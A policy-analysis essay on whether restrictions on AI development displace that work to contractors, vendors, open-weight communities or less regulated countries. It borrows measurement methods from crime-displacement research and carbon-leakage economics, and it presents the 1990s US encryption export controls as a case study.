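# Displacement of Restricted AI Development to Private and Non-State Actors

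## What displacement means and how it could be shown

Displacement of AI development occurs when a restriction stops or limits AI work in one place and causes it to appear in another. For example, a government might sign a treaty against some kind of military AI and then buy the same capability from a private firm. A customer turned away by one laboratory might find a supplier with looser rules. If a country bars a class of models, engineers who wanted to build them might open an office abroad. Restricted work may instead end or continue more slowly, and much of the argument over AI rules depends on how often each of these outcomes occurs.

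The idea draws heavily on criminology, where researchers have long asked whether a police crackdown prevents crime or moves it elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a guide for American police, lists five forms, in which offenders change the time, place, target, method or type of crime. When new offenders take over from arrested ones, the guide calls this replacement. That distinction is less useful for AI, because the capability exists whether the original developer relocates or another takes up the project. It therefore makes sense to count both as displacement, provided the restriction caused the change.

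The guide calls displacement benign when the relocated activity does less harm than the original and malign when it does more. The opposite of displacement is "diffusion of benefits", a fall in crime in places the police never targeted. In AI, this would be a laboratory adopting safeguards required by a rule that doesn't apply to it.

### Frontier models, open weights and compute

Many proposed restrictions target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, but definitions vary. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them as broadly trained, adaptable models that could threaten public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert make a biological weapon. This definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for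 particularly capable general-purpose AI.

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model learned in training. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, often counted in operations. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues estimated that creating the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars and that running a finished one cost vastly less. As a result, few organisations can build a frontier model, but a great many can use one that somebody else has built.

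An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of an open-source model also releases things like the code and training data, under terms that let anyone use, study, change and share them. A developer can switch off a chatbot but cannot delete copies of weights from other people's machines. Weights can spread even when the developer limits their release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the file on several websites. The next month a Stanford team spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT through distillation, which means training one model to imitate a stronger one's outputs. The team trained LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model.

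Compute appeals to regulators because they can measure it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 operations as a first marker for models that might need oversight, but acknowledged that better data and algorithms could reach the same performance with less compute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no compute threshold. The choice between compute and capability affects displacement, because a developer facing a compute limit can avoid the rule by staying just under the limit, without moving anywhere.

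### Who is restricted, and by what

Restrictions on AI can apply to states, through treaties, or to laboratories, through laws such as the EU's AI Act, which prohibits systems that pose an "unacceptable" risk. Laboratories also restrict themselves through published policies, and they can restrict their customers. Anthropic's ban on using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons restricted the US Defense Department, which fought the ban.

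Export controls are rules that require a government licence before a good, program or service reaches foreign countries or persons. In the United States the main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department administers through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The controls cover goods such as chips, as well as software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export even inside the United States, though the rule exempts permanent residents. A company may therefore need a licence to show a file to one of its own foreign employees.

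The US Commerce Department can publish a general rule. It can also put an organisation on the Entity List, after which exports to it need a licence that the department usually refuses. Or it can tell a single company, in an unpublished "is-informed" letter, that certain transactions now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that these letters often precede broader public restrictions.

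Export controls fit AI awkwardly because most customers use frontier models over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 said that remote access to software was not an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm briefing, contrasts those opinions with the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter on two Anthropic models, which treated access itself as controlled. A bill in Congress would give the department the power it assumed in the letter. For now, it is hard to say exactly whom American export controls restrict.

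### Where the work goes

A government whose AI development is restricted can most easily shift the work to contractors. Kris (2026), in *Non-State Entities and National Security*, notes that defence and intelligence agencies use large numbers of them, even for core intelligence work. A rule that limits what officials or soldiers do might not apply to a contractor's staff unless its drafters included them.

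Commercial vendors sell finished products to many buyers. Kris notes that big technology companies, unlike traditional arms makers, earn much of their money from civilian and foreign customers, so they can refuse a government. Vendors therefore both take on work that others are not allowed to do and impose restrictions of their own.

Open-source communities have no head office and often no customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly build new versions of models instead of only running them. The number of models is a poor measure of frontier work because much of this activity consists of adapting models that a well-funded developer trained first.

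When companies lobby, they most often name countries with weaker rules as the destination for displaced development. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will move AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the premise and calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth. Only a few countries have the compute, energy and skilled people that frontier training needs, though a small team can settle almost anywhere. *To Build or Not to Build* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, describes both such "regulatory flight" and organisations that consider the compliance work and drop the project. Abandoned projects leave no trace abroad, so people who look for displacement tend to miss them.

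### What only looks like displacement

An activity that flourishes elsewhere after being restricted may have done so without the restriction. Critics of US chip controls argue that the controls pushed China to build its own semiconductor industry. The Washington think tank FDD (2025), which favours the controls, replies that Beijing has paid billions into a national chip fund since 2014 and has included self-sufficiency in its industrial plans since 2015. The United States escalated its controls only in 2018. The controls therefore did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency, though these dates don't show how much they sped it up.

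Know-how also spreads when no restriction is driving it. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and seven months later DeepMind had developed Gopher, which outperformed it on a wide range of tests. Another group of researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and released their version openly. Anderljung and colleagues, who collected these cases, found that others commonly matched a new result within one to two years. The interval has since shrunk, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months. An unrestricted developer that catches up with a restricted one may therefore just be keeping the usual pace.

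Other moves exist only on paper. A company can register a subsidiary in a lenient country while the same engineers keep working in the same place, and a count of company registrations will include this as a departure. Shell companies can distort a count in a similar way. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), one shell company illegally obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for the Chinese firm Huawei until 2024. This was serious evasion, but the buyer was still Huawei, so counting the shell as a new, unrestricted firm would record a move that never took place.

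The policing literature has a good example of how to check a claim of displacement. After officers in Newport News, Virginia, closed a street-corner marijuana market, people claimed that the trade had moved to another corner. According to *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a manual from the US Justice Department's COPS Office, closer inspection showed that the other market sold heroin, was much smaller, and had none of the old dealers.

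### The missing counterfactual

Showing displacement requires knowing what would have happened without the restriction, which nobody can observe, though criminologists approximate it. The COPS Office manual advises police to measure crime before and after an operation in three areas: the target area, a second area where displaced crime would plausibly go, and a similar control area that the operation leaves alone. If crime falls by 100 offences in the target area, rises by 50 in the second area and stays flat in the control area, then about 50 offences moved and 50 were prevented. If crime also rises by 50 in the control area, the rise in the second area can be explained without displacement.

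A control area for frontier AI is difficult to find because there are few developers, they watch one another closely, and a major restriction on one changes the plans of the rest. Governments also tend to act after an alarming event, such as a rival's sudden progress, and that event continues to have effects of its own.

Analysts therefore rely on argument to construct the counterfactual. AI Frontiers argues that without the controls, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2019, bought many more, and probably become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. Each step is plausible, and the blocked 2019 sale is a solid starting point, but the later steps are conjecture. The same article judged in mid-2025 that the controls had done little to hold back the quality of Chinese models, which suggests that a restriction can severely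 limit one activity while barely affecting the one it was ultimately meant to slow.

Even the computing capacity that exists is only partly observable. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States by the end of 2025 and roughly 4.6 million in China. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which its author could not quantify, and the study does not cover Chinese use of foreign data centres through intermediaries. Both omissions leave out displaced activity, so totals of this kind will tend to understate displacement.

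Criminologists found less displacement than people expected where they could measure it properly. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review of 102 evaluations, which looked for displacement 572 times and found it 26 percent of the time. Diffusion of benefits was about as common, at 27 percent. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented. A newer review, CREST's *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, found some form of displacement in 38 of 69 studies. The figures are compatible because one study may test for several kinds of displacement and find only one.

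Neither figure gives a rate for AI, because displacement depends heavily on motive. Career criminals look for new opportunities where casual ones give up, and a state that wants a military capability is more like a career criminal than a casual one. Still, the crime studies are evidence against the assumption that whatever a government forbids will move elsewhere.

### What to measure, and with what evidence

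Three quantities describe a case of displacement. The first is the leakage rate, the share of the restricted activity that reappears among developers the rule does not reach. Climate economists use a similar ratio for emissions, which the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines as the increase outside the countries acting to cut emissions divided by the reduction inside them.

A restriction may also delay development by years, even if leakage is complete. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) observes that the debate over chip controls has shifted from whether they can contain China to "for how long" they can prolong its catching up. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on how people use the time.

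The last is the difference in oversight between the old developer and the new one, meaning who can inspect the work, demand records, or order it to stop. Kris worries that private firms in national security "don't answer to the voters", so capability can move out of the state without the same accountability. Oversight can also increase, as when work passes from a secret government programme to a company that regulators and courts can reach. Leakage of 10 percent could be worse than leakage of 90 percent if the 10 percent goes to developers nobody can inspect and the 90 percent reaches well-supervised firms five years late.

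No one kind of evidence covers all of this. Economic theory identifies the conditions under which a restriction moves work instead of reducing it, but not whether a particular case meets them. A survey of products sold abroad can prove that substitutes exist without showing whether the restriction caused them. Government and company records give dated figures on who did what, but only for activity that someone had to record. Usage data can show customers switching within days, but reveal little about where development went. Surveys of firms about leaving a strict jurisdiction measure intentions, which firms that dislike a rule have reason to exaggerate. Trade investigations uncover individual smuggling routes and shell companies, and the number that go undetected remains unknown. Technical measurements establish what unrestricted developers can build and how far behind they are, but not why.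 Case reports can follow a project from the developer that refused it to the one that took it on, which is as close to direct proof as the subject allows. They give almost no indication of how often this happens, because projects that are quietly dropped seldom make the news.

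## Theory: when a restriction moves development and when it reduces it

A simple model of leakage from climate economics also fits AI. In *Subglobal Climate Agreements and Energy-intensive Activities*, Lanz, Rutherford and Tilton (2013) derive the leakage rate for a product made in two regions when only one of them taxes carbon emissions. Replacing the two regions with restricted and unrestricted developers gives a formula with three inputs. The inputs are hard to measure for AI, but the formula shows which facts about a market determine how much development moves.

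### Deriving the leakage rate

Suppose both groups of developers supply the same kind of work to the same customers. The work could be training runs, finished models or access to them, as long as a unit from either group is equivalent. A new rule raises the restricted developers' costs, so they cut output. Because customers compete for less work, its price rises. The price here includes effort as well as money, so a customer who spends a month looking for a willing supplier faces a higher price.

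At the higher price, unrestricted developers do more work and some customers buy less. The price settles once these two changes add up to the amount the restricted developers stopped supplying. The leakage rate, L, is the share of that lost supply that unrestricted developers replace.

Three quantities determine that share. The letter s stands for the unrestricted developers' share of all output before the rule, between 0 and 1. Their supply elasticity, σ, is the percentage by which they increase output when the price rises by 1 percent. The demand elasticity, η, is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. (Economists usually give η a minus sign, which the formula drops.)

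Now let the market start at 100 units and the price rise by 1 percent. Unrestricted developers supply 100s units, and adding σ percent to that gives σs extra units. Customers buy η fewer units. Restricted output must have fallen by the sum of the two, so the leakage rate is

L = σs / (σs + η)

The table works through two invented markets, in each of which the price rises by 10 percent.

| | Market A (s = 0.3, σ = 2, η = 0.5) | Market B (s = 0.1, σ = 1, η = 1) |
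|---|---|---|
| Restricted output | 70 → 59 | 90 → 79 |
| Unrestricted output | 30 → 36 | 10 → 11 |
| Total output | 100 → 95 | 100 → 90 |
| Leakage rate | 6/11, about 55% | 1/11, about 9% |

Restricted developers give up 11 units in each market. Unrestricted developers pick up 6 of them in market A but only 1 in market B, where they start small and expand slowly, and where customers are more willing to go without.

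The formula does not include how strongly the restricted developers react to the rule. As Lanz and colleagues point out, this changes the amount of work that moves and the amount that disappears in the same proportion. A stricter rule therefore displaces more work without raising the leakage rate. This approximation works best for mild rules. If the elasticities in market A stayed the same at every price, a complete ban on the restricted developers' work would raise the price by about 62 percent, and about 69 percent of the work would leak.

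AI work can fall almost anywhere in this range. For frontier training, σ is probably low, at least for some years, because few countries can support it. For an existing open-weight model, σ is enormous because unrestricted suppliers can copy it almost without limit. Demand matters just as much. An army that must have a certain capability has an η near zero, so nearly all the work moves as long as someone unrestricted can expand.

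Ordinary customers may also be hard to deter. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that if suppliers severely restricted access without offering a governed alternative, customers would use AI tools through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, and turn to providers outside Western rules. In the formula's terms, this implies that η is low and σ is high for access to models, whatever their values are for building models.

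### When a restriction increases total risk

Even at 55 percent leakage, less work takes place than before. Total risk can still rise if the work becomes more dangerous when it moves. Let r be the risk per unit of unrestricted work divided by the risk per unit of restricted work. For each unit that restricted developers give up, the rule removes one unit of risk and adds L times r, so total risk rises only if

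L × r > 1

In market A, the restriction backfires if r exceeds about 1.8. Restricted developers give up 11 units, which removes 11 units of risk, and unrestricted developers add 6 units, each carrying a risk of r. If r is 2, they add 12 units of risk and the restriction backfires. If r is 1.5, they add 9, so the restriction achieves less than a fifth of its apparent reduction in risk. In market B, r would have to exceed 11 for the restriction to backfire. If unrestricted work is no more dangerous than restricted work, the restriction cannot backfire in this model, because L never exceeds 1.

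Lanz and colleagues use the same ratio in their emissions formula and note that carbon leakage can exceed 100 percent when untaxed producers are much dirtier than taxed ones. Engineers can measure the carbon in a ton of copper, but r for AI is a judgement. r would be above 1 if unrestricted developers skipped safety testing or answered to no regulator, and below 1 if they could build only weaker systems.

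Rules often make the remaining restricted work safer as well as reducing its amount, and the backfire condition does not account for this. Suppose the rule in market A also required safeguards that cut the risk of each of the 59 remaining restricted units by 10 percent. The safeguards would remove another 5.9 units of risk, and r would have to exceed 2.8 before total risk rose. A rule that mainly requires safeguards can therefore reduce total risk even with much more leakage than one that mainly stops work.

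An average leakage rate can also be a poor measure of risk, because a few models may account for most of the risk. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a frontier model's capabilities are dangerous only if access to them significantly raises the risk of harm beyond what it would be without the model. By that standard, the first freely available model that can help design a pathogen adds most of the risk, and later ones add little. A restriction with a leakage rate of 5 percent could still fail if the 5 percent included that first model.

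### Fixed costs, learning and delay

In the formula, unrestricted output can grow in small steps, but a frontier developer has to pay for a data centre and a training run before it has anything to offer. Leakage might therefore be close to zero over a wide range of prices and then jump when one company or government decides to pay.

Lanz and colleagues applied their theory to copper and found that fixed investment largely keeps production in place. Mines and smelters are expensive and last a long time, so their owners mostly keep running them and accept lower returns under a carbon tax. In their simulation, a tax of $50 per ton of carbon dioxide in highly industrialised countries cut emissions there by less than 1 percent. In the long run, higher emissions elsewhere offset about 30 percent of that cut, and the location of the industry hardly changed. An AI developer's data centre also makes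 it harder to move, but chips go out of date within a few years and staff can leave sooner.

Over time, unrestricted developers can build new capacity, which raises σ, and customers can find other ways of meeting their needs, which raises η. The leakage rate falls if customers adapt faster than unrestricted developers expand.

Unrestricted developers who take on extra work get better at it, so even a temporary restriction can create a permanent competitor. Learning can also reduce leakage. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, describe how a carbon price encourages cleaner technology, which then spreads to places without a carbon price and lowers emissions there too, an effect economists call negative leakage. Safeguards or testing methods that laboratories develop to satisfy an AI rule could spread in the same way.

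The formula also omits how a restriction affects the market for the things developers buy. When taxed firms burn less coal and oil, fuel gets cheaper and untaxed firms burn more. *Understanding Carbon Leakage* (Böhringer and Rosendahl, 2026) simulates European climate policy and finds that this fuel-market effect causes more leakage than the competitive disadvantage of taxed firms, unless fuel supply is quite elastic and fuel demand quite inelastic. It also finds that the two effects reinforce each other. In AI, the equivalent of fuel would be advanced chips. If a rule led restricted laboratories to order fewer chips while factories kept making the same number, the spare chips would go to someone else and the formula would understate leakage, unless an export control stopped them.

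Finally, the formula compares the market before and after a restriction and ignores how long the move takes. Commey (2026) models this delay in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, where a laboratory must decide how widely to release a model useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds the model, two groups look for a substitute. One consists of sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. The other consists of the many independent organisations and software maintainers who would use the model for defence.

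Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant chance λ per unit of time, so the average wait is 1/λ. In his baseline, λ is 0.95 per year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance that a group has found a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which after one year is about 61 percent for adversaries and 50 percent for defenders. Immediate release would have raised both to 100 percent, so withholding the model has held back defenders more than the adversaries it was supposed to stop. Commey proves that this happens whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, provided the model is equally useful to both.

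The two rates are assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that laboratories should release their models. Casual attackers seldom have another way to get the capability, so public release gives them nearly its full benefit, and nobody can recall published weights. He compares four policies, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions. Each is best for some values of the inputs, and how often each is best depends strongly on the range of values he allows. The model is most useful for correcting discussions of delay that ignore who is delayed, since a restriction that delays everybody by a year is very different from one that delays only the people who would have fixed the vulnerabilities.

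### Measured leakage in carbon pricing and crime prevention

AI has no long record of taxes and caps from which to estimate L, so the best guide to its plausible size comes from fields that have one. Carbon has the largest literature. Chen and colleagues reviewed studies of emissions trading systems, which cap total emissions and let firms trade permits. Across 25 modelling studies, leakage ranged from −8 percent to 90 percent, with a mean of 27 percent.

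Much of that spread comes from differences in how many emitters a scheme covers. Each additional 10 percent of global emissions under a scheme lowered the estimated leakage rate by about 4.7 percentage points. The formula predicts this decrease, because wider coverage means a smaller s. In one study they cite, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28 percent to 3 percent when China joined the European Union's efforts. Modelling choices also affect the estimates. Lanz and colleagues describe a steel study in which representing production technology in more detail cut the projected rate from 53 to 26 percent.

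Leakage in observed trade is usually smaller. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimated leakage rates for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median was about 3 percent, but a minority of cases with much higher rates raised the mean to 14 percent. Small open economies and sectors such as basic metals had the highest rates. A small country that acts alone is like a restricted developer with a tiny market share, because the rule applies to almost none of its competitors.

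The low figures deserve somewhat less weight because most of the trade studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed cover the early years of the European scheme, when governments gave vulnerable industries generous free permits. A restriction this mild displaces little activity even if its leakage rate is high, and small displacements are hard to detect.

Investment is the exception. Four studies found that firms subject to emissions trading moved investment to places without it, especially in industries that depend less on expensive plant. Chinese pilot schemes had this effect even though their average carbon price was only about $5 a ton. AI companies might similarly keep their existing laboratories where they are but build the next data centre abroad. The change would not show up in current output for years.

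Electricity may be a closer comparison for access to AI models, because both cross borders easily. Chen and colleagues cite a model of California's scheme that estimated leakage at 45 percent, because the state's power companies can buy from generators in neighbouring states. Observed data from American regional schemes also show extra generation outside the regulated area, though the overall estimate is not statistically significant.

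Evidence from crime prevention also points to limited leakage. Displacement is the exception, and spillover benefits are about as common as displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), the source of the police guide's figures, reviews 102 projects that used situational measures, which make a crime harder to commit in a particular place, for instance through better locks or lighting. Many offenders give up when they meet a locked door, which corresponds to a high η, and casual misusers of AI might do the same.

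### The dispute over regulatory flight

Everything so far assumes that rules apply to developers based on where they are, so a developer can escape them by moving. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, accepted in 2023 that strict rules could be counterproductive if companies left for more lenient countries, which they called regulatory flight. They suggested regulating which models people in a jurisdiction can use. Few people would emigrate to get a different model, so a company that moved abroad would still have to comply if it wanted to sell to those who stayed, as most companies would. Scholars believe similar pressures have led companies to follow Californian and EU rules elsewhere, which they call the California Effect and the Brussels Effect.

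The EU's AI Act also applies to some developers outside the EU. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), some scholars see these provisions as an attempt to remove the advantage of relocating. This approach can work where the danger comes from products sold at home. It does little about a model trained and used abroad to attack computers at home, or about a foreign government that develops AI for its own use.

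In *To Build or Not to Build*, the phrase also covers organisations that choose not to develop a technology in strict regions, whether or not they build it elsewhere, so a list of such cases would mix displacement with reduction. According to the paper, uncertainty about how to interpret new rules can also slow development, which makes it even harder to tell whether an organisation has left or only paused.

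Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expects AI companies to behave like the clients of offshore finance. In his example, a firm wants to sell election misinformation, which its own country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the model from an Irish firm, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. He also notes that shipowners register a disproportionate number of large vessels in Panama and Liberia to avoid stricter rules on safety, tax and labour, while operating them from elsewhere. Since ships are big and easy to track, he reasons that software will be harder to control.

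The comparison with ship registration fits the use of AI better than its development. Nussbaum's imaginary firm licenses a model that someone else trained, and a new registration would not give it the cluster of advanced chips needed to train its own. He acknowledges that the most effective systems in 2023 belonged to large firms with much to lose, and his argument depends on models becoming smaller and cheaper. The spread of open-weight models since then supports that prediction, though training the most capable ones still takes a great deal of compute.

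OpenAI (2025) warned of "regulatory arbitrage" in a letter to the White House science office. The letter lists among China's advantages that American state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. Chinese developers would gain ground without anyone relocating, although *Mutually Assured Deregulation* treats the warning as a prediction of relocation. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills before state legislatures that year and asked for federal relief from state rules for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the government, so it had an interest in making the danger sound large.

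OpenAI made the relocation argument in a submission to the British government the next month. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the company as writing that developers choose where to train models by "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". Only the last clearly favours a country with weak rules. A strict country can have clear rules, and cheap electricity may matter more than clarity or ease of compliance.

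*Mutually Assured Deregulation* replies that rules slow AI developers much less than companies say. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and the Chinese technology company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. The article follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford in blaming Europe's lag in technology mostly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and restrictive immigration policy. It also cites a British programme that lets financial firms test products under supervision. Participants received authorisation 40 percent faster than usual, and those that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though firms good enough to finish might have attracted more anyway.

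In the model, this dispute is about how much a rule raises the price. The price increase determines how much work is lost, while L determines only what share of that work reappears elsewhere. If testing and documentation cost a laboratory very little, hardly any work moves even at a leakage rate of 90 percent. If a rule forbids a capability outright, low compliance costs do not show that little work will move.

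The article also reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one, in a public ranking based on users' votes, shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. It uses this to argue that a lead is too short-lived to justify giving up safety rules to preserve it. But rivals who catch up that fast can also quickly supply whatever a restricted developer stops supplying, so the same evidence is also a reason to doubt that a one-country limit on capabilities would last long.

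These positions mostly treat other countries' rules as given. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold instead model regulation as a game in which governments and companies respond to each other. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for instance by extending its law abroad. Companies can then withdraw from the market, as Google and Meta did in China instead of complying with its censorship laws. A company that withdraws gives up its customers there but keeps its developers where they are, so the customers have to find another supplier or go without.

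Governments compete for AI investment, and companies play them off against one another. *AI regulation* (2025), which sets out the model, argues that governments must choose between two risks. They can let companies seek out the loosest rules, or insist on their own rules and accept that companies will have to build separate products for each market. The article interprets the January 2025 executive order that rescinded several Biden-era AI safety measures as a possible invitation to companies to move to the United States. The order also makes it harder for any country to keep stricter rules. The article predicts that most governments will insist on their own rules on matters such as compute and training data, and cooperate with allies where they benefit.

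If they are right, s and σ are partly political choices. A lenient government that subsidises data centres for incoming developers raises σ, and a group of allied countries that adopts a common rule lowers s. A leakage rate that a government estimates before it acts could therefore soon be out of date, because other governments will respond to the rule.

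## Product surveys: encryption under US export controls

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Through most of the 1990s, American companies needed a government licence to export strong encryption, and they complained that they were losing business to foreign firms. Researchers tried to show this by counting the encryption products made abroad. The case often comes up in the 2026 debate over AI models, and it is unusual because records exist from both during and after a control on software.

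### Key lengths and licences

The strength of a cipher depends largely on the length of its key, measured in bits, because an attacker can try every possible key and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. DES, which the US government adopted in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data, used a 56-bit key.

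The government originally classed nearly all encryption as a munition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a legal history. Exporters applied to the State Department, which did not have to consider whether the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere, so officials could legally ignore displacement.

In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed with industry on faster export approval for encryption products with keys of up to 40 bits. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and concluded that it was probably a political compromise. The council's *Export Controls* (1996) also describes how little protection 40-bit keys gave. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke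 a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using one $83,000 graphics computer.

Late in 1996 President Clinton moved export control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add "key recovery" within two years, which meant that a third party would hold a spare key that the police could obtain. The administration dropped this condition in September 1998. By then, a $250,000 machine had broken a 56-bit key. From January 2000, after a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most customers outside seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism, although sales to foreign governments remained more restricted.

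### Counting foreign products

Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began a running survey of encryption products in 1993 with Lance Hoffman of George Washington University. By December 1997 the survey listed 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) updated the foreign list, adding 149 products in three weeks. The researchers posted a call for information on cryptography mailing lists and read trade magazines and buyers' guides, but found most of the new products through web searches.

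At least 167 of the 805 foreign products, about a fifth, used algorithms that the survey classified as strong, such as Triple DES and the Swiss cipher IDEA, which have much longer keys than DES. Many of the others used DES, which American firms could by then export fairly freely.

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise long after the main restrictions had ended. Schneier, a cryptographer, asked readers of his blog and newsletter for products, which produced a list of about 600. The team then searched Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub and raised the total to 865, which they call a lower bound.

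| Survey | Foreign products | Countries | American products |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 outside the US | 963 |
| May 1999 | 805 | 35 outside the US | not recounted |
| February 2016 | 546 | 55 including the US | 304 |

The 2016 team could not assign 15 products to any country. Of the foreign products, 44 percent were free and 34 percent were open source. Schneier and colleagues argued against laws that would force companies to build backdoors for the police into their products, and concluded that criminals could easily switch to a foreign alternative.

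They also wrote that the 1999 researchers had shown that export restrictions "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption around the world. The 1999 survey doesn't support a claim that strong. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that foreign development was continuing and spreading to more countries, which could have happened even if the controls had slowed it.

### What a product count can't show

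Foreign firms might have made many of these products even without the controls. The internet was growing quickly, and Hoffman and colleagues thought that online commerce and new technical standards had caused much of the growth in products for protecting communications.

About 41 percent of the encryption products surveyed in 1997 were foreign, compared with 63 percent in 2016. If American controls had been the main reason for developing encryption abroad, one might expect the foreign share to have fallen once the controls were gone. Its rise suggests that much of the foreign industry would have appeared anyway, although foreign firms may have kept skills and customers they gained under the controls. The comparison is weak because the surveys collected products differently, and very few products from 1999 were still on the 2016 list.

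Some of the growth between 1997 and 1999 may also reflect a more thorough search. Mexico's total rose from one product to six because the researchers discovered Seguridata, a company founded in 1996. Its products might already have existed when the previous survey closed.

Counting products also gives a little-used free program the same weight as a successful commercial one. The 1999 list included Check Point, an Israeli firewall maker with more than 77,000 installations, alongside products that may have had hardly any users. A panel that advised the Commerce Department on encryption wrote in 1998 that the number of foreign products was "not an accurate measure of the impact of controls". Hoffman and colleagues reprinted the panel's findings as an appendix to their survey.

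Quality is another problem. The National Research Council reported that Trusted Information Systems had brochures for more than 800 products but physical copies of fewer than 10 percent of them. The council's committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found basic mistakes. One British product accepted a one-character key, and an Israeli one let the user set the minimum key length to zero. The committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average. Hoffman and colleagues, who had bought or downloaded a number of foreign products over the years, also judged the average quality of foreign and American products to be about the same.

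The people who produced the evidence also had a stake in the controls. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, partly funded the 1999 survey. Two of its five authors worked for Network Associates, a security company that had bought Trusted Information Systems and was directly affected by the controls. These interests gave them a reason to search hard and count generously, but that doesn't make the list wrong, since anyone could check whether a product existed.

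The government's own study came from the Commerce Department and the NSA, which helped run the controls. Reinsch (1996), the Commerce official in charge of export administration, told the Senate in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* that NSA analysts had tested 28 foreign products and found some less secure than advertised. The study also surveyed about 200 American firms, of which 36 replied, and Reinsch concluded that many companies were unwilling or unable to quantify their losses.

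Attempts to estimate the cost of displacement were less successful than the product counts. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* cites a forecast by the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Plausible figures ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year, counting only dedicated security products, to tens of billions, counting every product that might include encryption.

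Part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as a lost sale. An American company might decide not to bid for a contract because it expected to be refused a licence. It might bid with weak encryption and lose, or lose for several reasons the customer never explained. Some customers never contacted an American company. Companies had records of only some of these losses, and the NSA's reported approval rates excluded products that firms had withdrawn after an informal warning.

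### How the work left the United States

Individual cases are better evidence that the controls drove sales abroad. The National Research Council heard about an American bank that wanted encryption for its branch in China. The State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. The controls plainly drove this sale abroad, even though the customer was an American company protecting its own communications.

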